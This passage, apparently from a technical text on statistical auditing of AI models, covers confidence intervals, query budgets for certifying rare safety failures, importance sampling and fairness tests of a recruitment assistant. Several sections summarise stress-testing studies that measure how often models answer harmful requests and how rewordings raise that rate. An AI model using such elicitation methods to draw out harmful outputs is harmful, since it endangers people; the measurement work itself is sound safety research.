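which statisticians call the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent losses has an approximately normal distribution. Solving it for n gives 385 queries for ε = 0.05 at a violation rate of 50%, and 73 at a rate of 5%.

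The first figure is reasonable. Exact binomial calculations show that about 400 queries are enough for ε = δ = 0.05 in the worst case, so nearly half of Hoeffding's 738 are unnecessary when the loss is 0 or 1. The second figure is too low, because with 73 queries and a 5% violation rate the auditor expects fewer than four violations, and the distribution of such a small count is far from normal.

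The interval is worst when the auditor sees no violations, because it shrinks to the single point 0. If the true violation rate is 2%, 13% of audits with 100 queries will find no violations. A few other audits also produce intervals that miss the true rate, so the "95%" interval contains it only about 87% of the time.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The simulations used 100 true accuracies drawn evenly between 0 and 1, with 200 datasets for each accuracy and size. At 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on average. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the same data, also covered it less than 95% of the time. In simulations with clustered questions, Miller's clustered standard errors didn't fix the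 problem at these sizes. The Wald interval's coverage is usually even lower in a safety audit, because the audited model's violation rate is usually close to zero, where the interval does worst.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* shows this by fixing the true rate. For high accuracies and fewer than 50 cases, coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) was often below 90% and sometimes below 60%. A low violation rate has the same effect as a high accuracy, because swapping R and 1 − R doesn't change the formula.

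Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every rate R for which the estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of R, with the standard error calculated from R instead of from the estimate, so it keeps a sensible width when the sample contains no violations. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for the same reason when reporting success rates of software agents from only a few runs each.

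Bowyer and colleagues agree that the Wald interval works well in large samples, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how large is large enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse when n is large. Later simulations by Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, support them on single rates. Arawjo favours the Wilson interval for 15 to 100 cases and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100. But for comparing two models on the same questions, Arawjo disagrees with them, finding that an older frequentist interval had better worst-case coverage than their Bayesian method.

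The choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson is less settled. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too wide, which is a fair complaint if the aim is 95% coverage on average. But the Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below 95% at particular rates. With 100 queries and a true rate of 0.17%, a single violation puts the interval's lower end above the true rate, so coverage is only 84%. An auditor who has promised a maximum chance of error should use Clopper–Pearson. The extra width is small in an audit of several hundred queries.

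### Thirty violations in a thousand queries

Suppose the limit on the violation rate is 5%, and the auditor finds 30 violations in 1,000 queries. The auditor will pass the assistant only if a one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is below the limit. By Hoeffding's inequality the bound is

0.03 + √(ln(20) / 2,000) = 0.03 + 0.0387 = 6.87%,

so the auditor can't pass it. For Clopper–Pearson, the auditor looks for the rate at which 30 or fewer violations would occur with probability 5%. That rate is 4.05%, so the assistant passes comfortably. If its true rate were 5%, the auditor would see so few violations only about once in 800 audits.

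| Method | Guarantee holds for | Upper bound | Pass at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | any loss from 0 to 1 | 6.87% | no |
| Empirical Bernstein | any loss from 0 to 1 | 5.33% | no |
| Bernstein, with V = R(1 − R) | any loss from 0 to 1 | 4.75% | yes |
| kl inequality | any loss from 0 to 1 | 4.51% | yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | losses of 0 or 1 | 4.05% | yes |
| Wilson | approximate | 4.02% | yes |
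| Normal approximation | approximate, poor for small counts | 3.89% | yes |

For the third row, the auditor finds the largest R that satisfies Bernstein's inequality, and so doesn't need to know V in advance. This also works for fractional losses, because their variance is at most R(1 − R).

With 1,000 queries and a 5% limit on violations, Clopper–Pearson allows an assistant to pass with up to 38 violations, while Hoeffding allows only up to 11. An assistant with a true violation rate of 3% would pass about 94% of the time under Clopper–Pearson and almost never under Hoeffding. Both methods keep the chance of passing a non-compliant assistant below 5%. The normal approximation allows up to 39 violations, so an assistant exactly at the limit would pass about 6% of the time.

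The same change of method changes the verdict in the running example, where the limit was 10% and the auditor found 60 violations in 750 queries. The verdict was "undecided" under the Hoeffding margin, but the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is 9.8%, so the assistant narrowly passes. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 10.2%, because that interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. The one-sided bound is the right one for a rule that limits false passes to 5%. The auditor should still name the method, and whether it is one-sided, before drawing any queries. Otherwise the company and its critics will each argue for the version that suits them.

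### The distance from the limit

To plan an audit, the auditor needs to know how many queries will give a compliant assistant a good chance of passing. An assistant whose true rate is closer to the limit may need many more queries than one whose rate is further away. Let Δ be the distance between the assistant's true rate and the limit.

With Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate has to be below the limit by √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) to justify a pass. Chance may also push the estimate above the true rate by the same amount. The two margins fit inside Δ if

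n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ².

The table compares this with the exact binomial calculation for a limit of 5%. In both columns, an assistant at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the assistant in question has at least a 95% chance.

| True violation rate | Distance Δ (points) | Queries by Hoeffding | Queries by Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 3,745 | about 180 |
| 2% | 3 | 6,658 | about 390 |
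| 3% | 2 | 14,979 | about 1,040 |
| 4% | 1 | 59,915 | about 4,650 |
| 4.5% | 0.5 | 239,659 | about 19,600 |

Halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, whichever method the auditor uses. The better method needs 12 to 20 times fewer queries here, but a borderline case still requires many.

The same calculation can start from a fixed number of queries and find how low an assistant's true rate must be for it to pass reliably. With 750 queries and a 10% limit, the auditor can promise a 95% chance of passing only to an assistant whose true rate is about 6.6% or lower. With Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate would have to be 1.1% or lower. A company that knows the number of queries can calculate this before the audit, and may reasonably ask for more queries if its own tests show a rate of 8%.

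The auditor usually doesn't know Δ in advance. They can estimate it from a small pilot and then draw a fresh sample sized to that estimate. Alternatively, *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin* describes a procedure that doesn't need Δ as an input. It keeps flipping a coin until it can decide which side of a limit the coin's rate lies on, and the expected number of flips is nearly proportional to 1/Δ². The procedure needs a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks, because a fixed-sample bound isn't valid if the auditor recomputes it after every query.

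### Why no method avoids the 1/ε²

Better inequalities have reduced the constant in the query budget, but the budget still grows as 1/ε². No method of analysing random queries can remove that factor if the auditor knows nothing in advance about the rate. The proof uses two assistants that are hard to tell apart.

Suppose assistant A breaks the rule on just under 45% of applications and assistant B on just over 55%. An auditor who can estimate any violation rate to within 0.05, except with probability δ, can also tell which assistant they are querying. They guess A if the estimate is below 50% and B otherwise, and they are wrong with probability at most δ whichever assistant it is. Estimating the rate therefore requires at least as many queries as telling A from B.

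Each response gives only a little evidence, because a violation is only slightly more likely from B than from A. The kl distance defined earlier measures this evidence. For rates of ½ − ε and ½ + ε it is

kl = 2ε ln((1 + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)) ≈ 8ε²,

which for ε = 0.05 is about 0.02 per query. Evidence from independent queries adds up, so n queries provide about 8nε².

The last step is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. It shows that for any rule the auditor might use to guess between A and B, the two probabilities of error sum to at least ½ exp(−n kl). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* uses it in the same way, to find how many votes people must cast before anyone can detect a slight preference for one model over another. Here the two errors sum to at most 2δ, so

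n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / kl ≈ ln(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²).

This bound has the same form as Hoeffding's budget, a logarithm of 1/δ divided by ε², but with a smaller constant. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the ½ in the inequality to about 0.69. With that value and ε = δ = 0.05, the auditor needs at least 97 queries. The best possible rule for telling A from B is to guess B if more than half of the responses are violations, and it needs about 270 queries. Hoeffding's 738 is less than three times that minimum in this case.

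The argument depends on violation rates near 50%, where the variance is greatest. An auditor who knows that the rate is low needs fewer queries, as Bernstein's inequality suggested. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) gives the corresponding lower bound for telling apart two coins with rates a and b. This takes at least on the order of m / (b − a)² flips, where m is the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. For the same difference between rates, the bound near 5% is about a tenth of the bound near 50%, but it still grows with the inverse square of the difference.

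The number of queries need not grow as 1/ε² if the auditor knows how the model works. Yan and Zhang point out that if the model is a linear classifier with d input features, and the inputs have a suitable distribution, an auditor who chooses queries carefully can learn the whole classifier with on the order of d ln(1/ε) queries. This is far fewer than 1/ε² when d is small and ε is tiny. The recruitment assistant writes its reasons with a language model, and nobody has a comparably simple description of which applications will make it break the rule.

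## Certifying that a safety failure is rare

For a serious safety failure, such as a chatbot explaining how to build a weapon, a regulator might require a rate below 1 in 10,000. An auditor using a one-sided Hoeffding bound with ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05 would need about 150 million queries to show this. The auditor can instead show it with 29,956 queries if none of them produces a failure.

### No failures in n queries

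If a model fails on a share p of the population, a random query produces no failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries produce none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out any rate at which a clean audit would have had a probability below δ. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which is p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for a count of zero. Solving for n gives the query budget,

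n = ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.0001 this is 29,956 queries with δ = 0.05, and 46,050 with δ = 0.01.

When p is small, the bound is close to ln(1/δ) / n. With δ = 0.05 that is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 750 queries with no failures show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.4%. A two-sided interval, like the one Nazeri and colleagues use, gives 3.7/n.

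The number of queries needed here grows as 1/p, compared with 1/p² under Hoeffding's bound. The difference arises because a loss that equals 1 once in 10,000 queries has a variance of about 0.0001, far below the worst-case variance of 1/4 that Hoeffding's bound allows for.

A short run without failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to a rule that lets an AI agent act without human approval after ten clean approvals in a row. Ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 25%. The paper adds that if a reviewer was rejecting the bad actions, the clean run is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent.

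The judge's errors matter more here than in an ordinary audit. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about 30 false alarms in 29,956 queries, so a person has to check every flag. Checking the flags doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, the auditor has to divide the bound by 0.6, which raises the budget to about 49,900 queries.

The bound also applies only to the population the auditor sampled. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models write a new last reply to each. They note that a sample of this size has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%, which is the rule of three in reverse. They compared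 the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private user data. For three of the models, the WildChat rates were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with tool use and long tasks, which WildChat barely contains. A clean result on WildChat would therefore be weak evidence that those failures are rare today.

### What one failure does to the budget

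If a single failure appears, 29,956 queries no longer certify a rate below 1 in 10,000. An auditor can plan for this by deciding beforehand to allow one failure and draw more queries. The table gives the exact number of queries needed for δ = 0.05 and the chance that each of two compliant models passes.

| Failures allowed | Queries needed | Pass chance if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Pass chance if it is 1 in 20,000 |
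|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 47,437 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 62,956 | 97% | 39% |

The zero-failure test needs the fewest queries, but it rejects about a quarter of models whose failure rate is one-tenth of the limit. A company confident in its model might reasonably choose a test that uses more queries.

The auditor has to choose the row before drawing any queries. Suppose they start with 29,956 queries, find one failure, and continue to 47,437 in the hope of finding no more. A model exactly at the limit passes at the first stage 5% of the time and at the second another 2.6% of the time, so its total chance of passing is 7.6%. If the company repairs the fault instead, the auditor needs a fresh sample.

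### Estimating a rare rate

Showing that a failure rate is below a limit takes far fewer queries than measuring the rate. For a rare failure, an absolute error is hard to interpret, so the auditor usually wants an estimate within, say, 10% of the true rate p.

The standard error of the estimate is about √(p/n), so the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in the sample. Relative accuracy therefore depends only on how many failures the auditor finds. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and a 95% margin of error of 10% requires about 384. If failures occur once in 10,000 queries, finding 384 takes 3.84 million queries.

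For a strict guarantee, the auditor can use Bernstein's inequality with an allowed error of ε = rp, where r is the relative error. The variance is at most p, which gives

n = (2 + 2r/3) ln(2/δ) / (r²p).

With r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 762/p, or 7.6 million queries for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes ten million queries.

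### From a certified rate to a number of failures

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can produce many failures if a model receives enough queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* gives the expected number of failures as Q × p, where Q is the query volume and p is the failure rate. A chatbot with a million messages a day and a certified rate below 1 in 10,000 could still fail up to 100 times a day on average. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At 2.5 billion messages, the same certificate would allow up to 250,000 failures a day on average.

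To certify that a model will fail less than once on average in Q queries, the auditor needs an upper bound of 1/Q on the failure rate, which takes about 3Q queries with no failures. If Q is the number of queries the model will receive in deployment, the audit must be about three times as large as the deployment, which is feasible before release only if the deployment is small.

The stress-testing paper's formula assumes that failures are independent, but the expected number of failures doesn't depend on that assumption. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% will fail five times on average in 1,000 actions and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. Only the 99.3% figure requires independence. If failures cluster, for example because one user repeats a dangerous request all afternoon, the average is still five, but a run of 1,000 actions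 is more likely to contain none.

### Importance sampling

Most queries in a plain random sample reveal nothing about a rare failure. In importance sampling, the auditor draws from another distribution, Q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the difference from the population's distribution, P. Each loss is multiplied by the likelihood ratio w(x) = P(x) / Q(x), the probability of drawing x from the population divided by the probability of drawing it from Q. The average stays correct because

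E_Q[w(X) ℓ(X)] = Σ Q(x) × (P(x) / Q(x)) × ℓ(x) = Σ P(x) ℓ(x) = R.

Suppose 1% of applications list military service, and the recruitment assistant mentions age in 1% of those and never in the others, so the overall violation rate is 1 in 10,000. The auditor draws 10,000 applications, half with military service and half without. Each application with military service has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. About 50 of the 5,000 applications with military service produce a violation, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 queries to find 50 violations.

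This is the same correction the auditor used earlier after oversampling applicants over sixty. It requires knowing both probabilities.

The auditor must also know roughly where the failures are. Kim and colleagues used an algorithm to locate them. They wrote school maths problems from templates, with about 100,000 variants of each, and found that failures were concentrated on a few variants. On one template, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved a single value of one number. The algorithm starts with a uniform sample, shifts towards values that produced failures, and repeats. On that template, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many model responses to reach an equally narrow interval, though in another case it needed less than four times as many. The algorithm can't start shifting until it finds a failure. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template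 with too few failures to measure, but a safety auditor would often face such cases.

### Harmful responses to a single query

The same technique works for one fixed query that a language model can answer in many ways. P is then the model's distribution over responses, and Q is the distribution of an altered version that gives harmful responses more often. Angell and colleagues tested this on five small open models with 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, none of which used jailbreak wording.

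The baseline comes from 10,000 responses sampled from each model to each request, more than 15 million in all. The table compares the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response among these samples with the share that drew a harmful response when each model answered once, choosing the most likely word fragment at every step.

| Model | One response per request | 10,000 responses per request |
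|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages count requests, so a request that draws one harmful response in 10,000 counts as much as one that draws a harmful response every time. They are also very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear in the last column even for a model that never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges make mistakes, but the table doesn't correct for them.

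Importance sampling reached estimates close to the baseline with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The comparison left out requests for which the baseline was zero, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. The baseline is also noisy. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

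An estimate for one request is weak evidence about similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. In a check on 100 requests with 100 responses each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

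### When the estimate is falsely low

Importance sampling is right on average over many audits, but a single audit can easily come out too low. If the assistant in the military-service example also breaks the rule on 1 in 10,000 of the other applications, the true rate rises to about 2 in 10,000. The auditor still draws 5,000 of the other applications, and in 61% of audits none of them produces a violation. The estimate is then about half the true rate, and its standard error doesn't reflect the missed violations. In the remaining audits, one violation with a weight of 1.98 is enough to raise the estimate to about 3 in 10,000.

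The 50 violations among applicants with military service don't help the auditor certify the rest of the population. For that, the auditor still has only the 5,000 ordinary queries, which can't show that the violation rate is below 0.06% even if none of them produces a violation. Importance sampling reduces the number of queries needed to measure failures the auditor already knows how to find, but not the number needed to show that there are no others.

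A low effective number of failures is a useful warning sign about an estimate. This number is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a failure's weight and the sums run over the failures in the sample. It equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one failure has nearly all the weight.

Liu and colleagues ran Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 responses and found effective numbers of failures between 1 and 6. The estimates were 31% and 44% too low for two categories of harmful request, and more than twice the baseline for a third category. These results may understate how good the method is. In the two categories with low estimates, the altered model gave harmful responses no more often than the original, which suggests that Liu and colleagues' version was poorly tuned. They were also comparing it with their own method, which had errors of 14%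 to 26% but a similarly low effective number of failures.

Their test of a changed definition is more worrying. On a small story-writing model, they tuned Angell and colleagues' method to find very toxic stories, and its estimate was within about 3% of the baseline. They then lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the samples. The new estimate was 58% too low because the altered model had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as failures. An auditor who overlooks a type of failure at the start would make the same kind of error, but would have no baseline to detect it.

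Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion on small models. Methods that search for failing inputs often find none in this range, so they estimate the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. In their experiments, the method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates carried a heavy penalty, which seems the right penalty for a safety certificate.

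An auditor can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long response, 10% of those produce a longer one, and so on, the auditor reaches an event with probability 1 in 10,000 after four steps. Each step needs only a modest sample. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. The approach needs only prompts and responses, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, an algorithm generated the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The approach also needs a measure of how close a response is to failing, which is easy to define for length but much harder for a sudden lapse.

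### A lower bound that is certain

When sampling finds no failures, the lower bound on the failure rate is zero. Nazeri and colleagues get a tighter bound for a single prompt from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a search finds several different harmful responses, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, because any harmful responses the search missed could only add to it.

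The calculation has no sampling error, so the bound holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ. The search can also save effort by stopping at a harmful partial response, because Nazeri and colleagues count every continuation of it as harmful too.

They compared this with plain sampling at an equal budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for roughly ten to a hundred responses. For one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1.0, sampling found no harmful responses and gave an interval from 0 to about 5%. The search raised the lower end to about 4 in 10 million. In other cases the new bound was as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to matter in practice. Sampling did better when harmful responses were common. For one prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, 10% of the sampled responses were harmful, so sampling gave a lower bound of 2.7%, while the search gave one below 1 in a trillion.

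This kind of lower bound proves that a failure is possible, but not that it is rare. The true rate for the Llama-3.2-3B prompt could be anywhere between 4 in 10 million and 5%, and only more samples without a failure can lower the upper end. The proof also depends on the judge, which in most of these experiments was a list of forbidden words. A harmless response containing one of those words would count as harmful.

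### Extrapolating to queries nobody has tried

A company may want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 future queries will be when it has tested only 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from the pattern among the worst queries in the test. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that among the highest scores

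ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

This straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to rarer queries.

For example, suppose the worst 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third each time the fraction of queries becomes ten times smaller. The worst 0.01% should therefore have a probability of at least 0.2%, and the worst 0.001% at least 1.7%.

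Jones and colleagues tested this with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error across all the test sizes they tried was 1.7 orders of magnitude. About a third of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A third is still far too many for a certificate that allows at most a 5% chance of error.

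The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't be true if attackers adapt to the model's responses. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie in the part of the distribution where the line is straight, and that the elicitation probabilities are accurate. Measuring those probabilities by sampling responses takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability of one specific harmful answer instead, which misses every other wording. They checked forecasts only for numbers of queries up to about a thousand times the size of the test, although they expect the method to extend further.

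Angell and colleagues replaced the specific answer with their importance-sampling estimates and accurately predicted the worst case among new queries. But they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the test and the "new" set. They also used the observed distribution of probabilities directly instead of fitting a line, so they can't predict anything worse than the worst query in the test.

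Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, give a guarantee for new prompts. They predict how many responses to a prompt it takes to get the first unsafe one. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, this number is 1/p on average. They then calibrate the prediction on a separate set of prompts, using a limited number of responses to each. If a new prompt comes from the same population as the calibration prompts, its first unsafe response comes no earlier than predicted with a probability of about 90%, or another chosen level, even if the original predictor was poor. The remaining 10% may include the most dangerous prompts, and the guarantee puts no limit on how soon those will produce an unsafe response.

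## Comparing groups to test fairness

The query budgets so far are for estimating a single rate, but most fairness rules compare two. To find out whether the recruitment assistant favours men over women, the auditor has to estimate how often it forwards applications from each group, and both estimates contain chance errors. Scoring is easier than before because "forward" and "reject" need no judge. The auditor scores each forwarded application 1 and each rejected one 0, and a group's average score is its selection rate.

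### Gap, ratio and equal opportunity

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. If the assistant forwards 40% of men and 32% of women, the gap is 8 percentage points.

The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts one group at a disadvantage. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures set out this rule (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024).

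Equal opportunity compares only the people who deserved a favourable decision. Here, it is the difference between the share of qualified women the assistant forwards and the share of qualified men. Equalised odds is stricter and also compares unqualified applicants.

A model can look fair by one of these measures and unfair by another. Suppose 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply are qualified, and the assistant forwards 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, regardless of sex. It then forwards 45% of men and 31% of women. The gap is 14 points and the ratio is 0.69, but the equal opportunity difference is zero.

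A model can also have a small gap but a low ratio. Yan and Zhang describe a small demographic parity gap as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule. This is true at high selection rates but not at low ones. A model that selects 5% of men and 1% of women has a gap of only 4 percentage points but a ratio of 0.2.

### The budget for a gap

The simplest way to estimate a gap to within 5 points is to estimate each group's rate to within 2.5 points. Either estimate could fail, so the auditor allows each a failure probability of 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

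n = ln(2/0.025) / (2 × 0.025²) = 3,506 queries per group.

The auditor can do much better by applying the inequality to the gap itself. In its general form, for an estimate built from independent queries, Hoeffding's inequality is

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε² / Σc²),

where c is the most that one query can change the estimate. For a single rate, each of n queries can change the average by 1/n, so Σc² = 1/n, which gives the formula from the section on query budgets. A gap depends on 2n queries, n from each group, and each can change it by 1/n. Σc² is therefore 2/n, and

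n = ln(2/δ) / ε² = 1,476 queries per group.

The first calculation allows for both estimates being 2.5 points off in opposite directions, which rarely happens when the errors are independent. De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) note in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* that the variance of the gap is the sum of the two groups' variances. If these are equal, the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one rate, rather than twice, which halves the budget. The rest of the saving comes from not having to split δ between two statements. The larger budget, however, guarantees the accuracy of both selection rates as well as the gap.

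Even the method that needs fewer queries takes 2,952 in total, four times as many as estimating a single rate. With the 750 queries in the running example, split evenly between the groups, the margin of error on the gap is 9.9 points. An auditor who finds that the assistant forwards 150 of 375 men and 120 of 375 women can conclude only that the gap is between −2 and 18 points. The normal approximation, which is reasonable for counts this large, gives a margin of 6.8 points, which suggests that the gap is probably real.

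### When one group is small

If the auditor draws applications at random from the whole log, a small group supplies few of them. Let π be the smaller group's share of the log. Out of N random draws, about πN come from that group and (1 − π)N from the other. The same inequality gives

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε² π(1 − π)),

which for small π is close to 738/π when ε = δ = 0.05.

| Smaller group's share | Total queries with random draws |
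|---|---|
| 50% | 2,952 |
| 10% | 8,198 |
| 5% | 15,533 |
| 1% | 74,523 |

Nearly all of the queries in the last row go to the larger group, whose rate the auditor already knows precisely. If the auditor samples each group separately, 2,952 queries are enough whatever the value of π. But the auditor must then know each applicant's group before sending the query, which is easier through the audit API than through the résumé portal.

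The variance of the gap is smallest when the number of queries in each group is proportional to that group's standard deviation, so an even split is not always the most efficient. De Vos and colleagues consider this approach, known as Neyman sampling, unrealistic because an auditor who knew the standard deviations could work out the selection rates from them. In ordinary cases, an even split needs only slightly more queries. With selection rates of 50% and 10%, the ideal split is five to three, which saves only about 6% of the queries.

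An auditor interested in several attributes can reuse the same responses, since each applicant has a sex, an age and an ethnic group. In experiments on three public datasets, de Vos and colleagues found that sharing responses between audits of different attributes generally made the estimates more accurate. But planning the sample jointly over every combination of attributes sometimes made the estimates less accurate as the number of attributes grew. One likely reason is that the number of combinations grows so quickly that the 750 queries could not cover them all. Ten yes-or-no attributes, for example, produce 1,024 combinations.

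### Why ratios need more queries

The four-fifths rule allows one group's selection rate to be up to one fifth lower than another's. If the assistant forwards half of the men, the rate for women can be up to 10 percentage points lower. If it forwards 5% of the men, the rate for women can be at most one point lower, so the auditor has to detect a much smaller difference.

A standard approximate interval for a ratio starts from its logarithm. If the assistant forwards x₁ of n₁ women and x₂ of n₂ men, the standard error of the logarithm is

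√(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂).

For 120 of 375 women and 150 of 375 men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8, and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.098. Dividing and multiplying 0.8 by exp(1.96 × 0.098) gives a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.97. The interval includes values both below and above 0.8, so the audit can't settle whether the assistant meets the four-fifths rule.

If the job is more competitive and the assistant forwards 12 of 375 women and 15 of 375 men, the ratio is still 0.8, but its interval is 0.38 to 1.69. The margin on the gap shrinks from 6.8 points to 2.7 because lower rates have less variance. The precision of a ratio, however, depends mostly on the number of people selected, which is now a tenth of what it was before.

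An auditor who needs only a verdict can avoid dividing by an uncertain number. Women's selection rate is at least four-fifths of men's exactly when

(women's rate) − 0.8 × (men's rate) ≥ 0,

and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the left-hand side, with Σc² = 1.64/n. The table shows how many queries per group would give a perfectly even-handed assistant a 95% chance of passing, if an assistant whose ratio is below four-fifths may pass at most 5% of the time.

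| Selection rate in both groups | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 983 | about 440 |
| 20% | 6,142 | about 1,780 |
| 5% | 98,260 | about 8,400 |
| 1% | about 2.5 million | about 44,000 |

Hoeffding's inequality does especially badly at low rates, as it does when estimating a single rate. Even the better method needs about a hundred times as many queries at a 1% rate as at 50%.

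### Equal opportunity needs true outcomes

An auditor can test demographic parity using only each applicant's group and the model's decision. Testing equal opportunity also requires knowing which applicants deserved a favourable decision, and the auditor cannot learn that by querying the model.

Even when labels are available, an audit must label more applicants than it can use, because only qualified applicants count towards the estimate. If 30% of each group is qualified, finding 1,476 qualified people per group means labelling about 4,920 applicants per group.

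Often the labels are missing for a whole class of people. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it gives them one. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and 540 of them repay. If 100 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have repaid, the bank approved 540 of 640 creditworthy people, or 84%. If 300 of them would have repaid, it approved 540 of 840, or 64%. The bank's records are consistent with both possibilities, and more years of such records would not show which is true.

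*Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who can fill this gap by overriding some rejections. It measures the audit by its cost rather than its number of queries. The auditor pays a small fee for each rejected person they examine, and a much larger amount for each one they approve who then defaults. For example, if an examination costs £10 and a default costs £5,000, approving 100 rejected applicants of whom 30 default would cost £151,000.

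Their main algorithm, RS-Audit, estimates the approval rate among people with a given outcome in a given group as follows:

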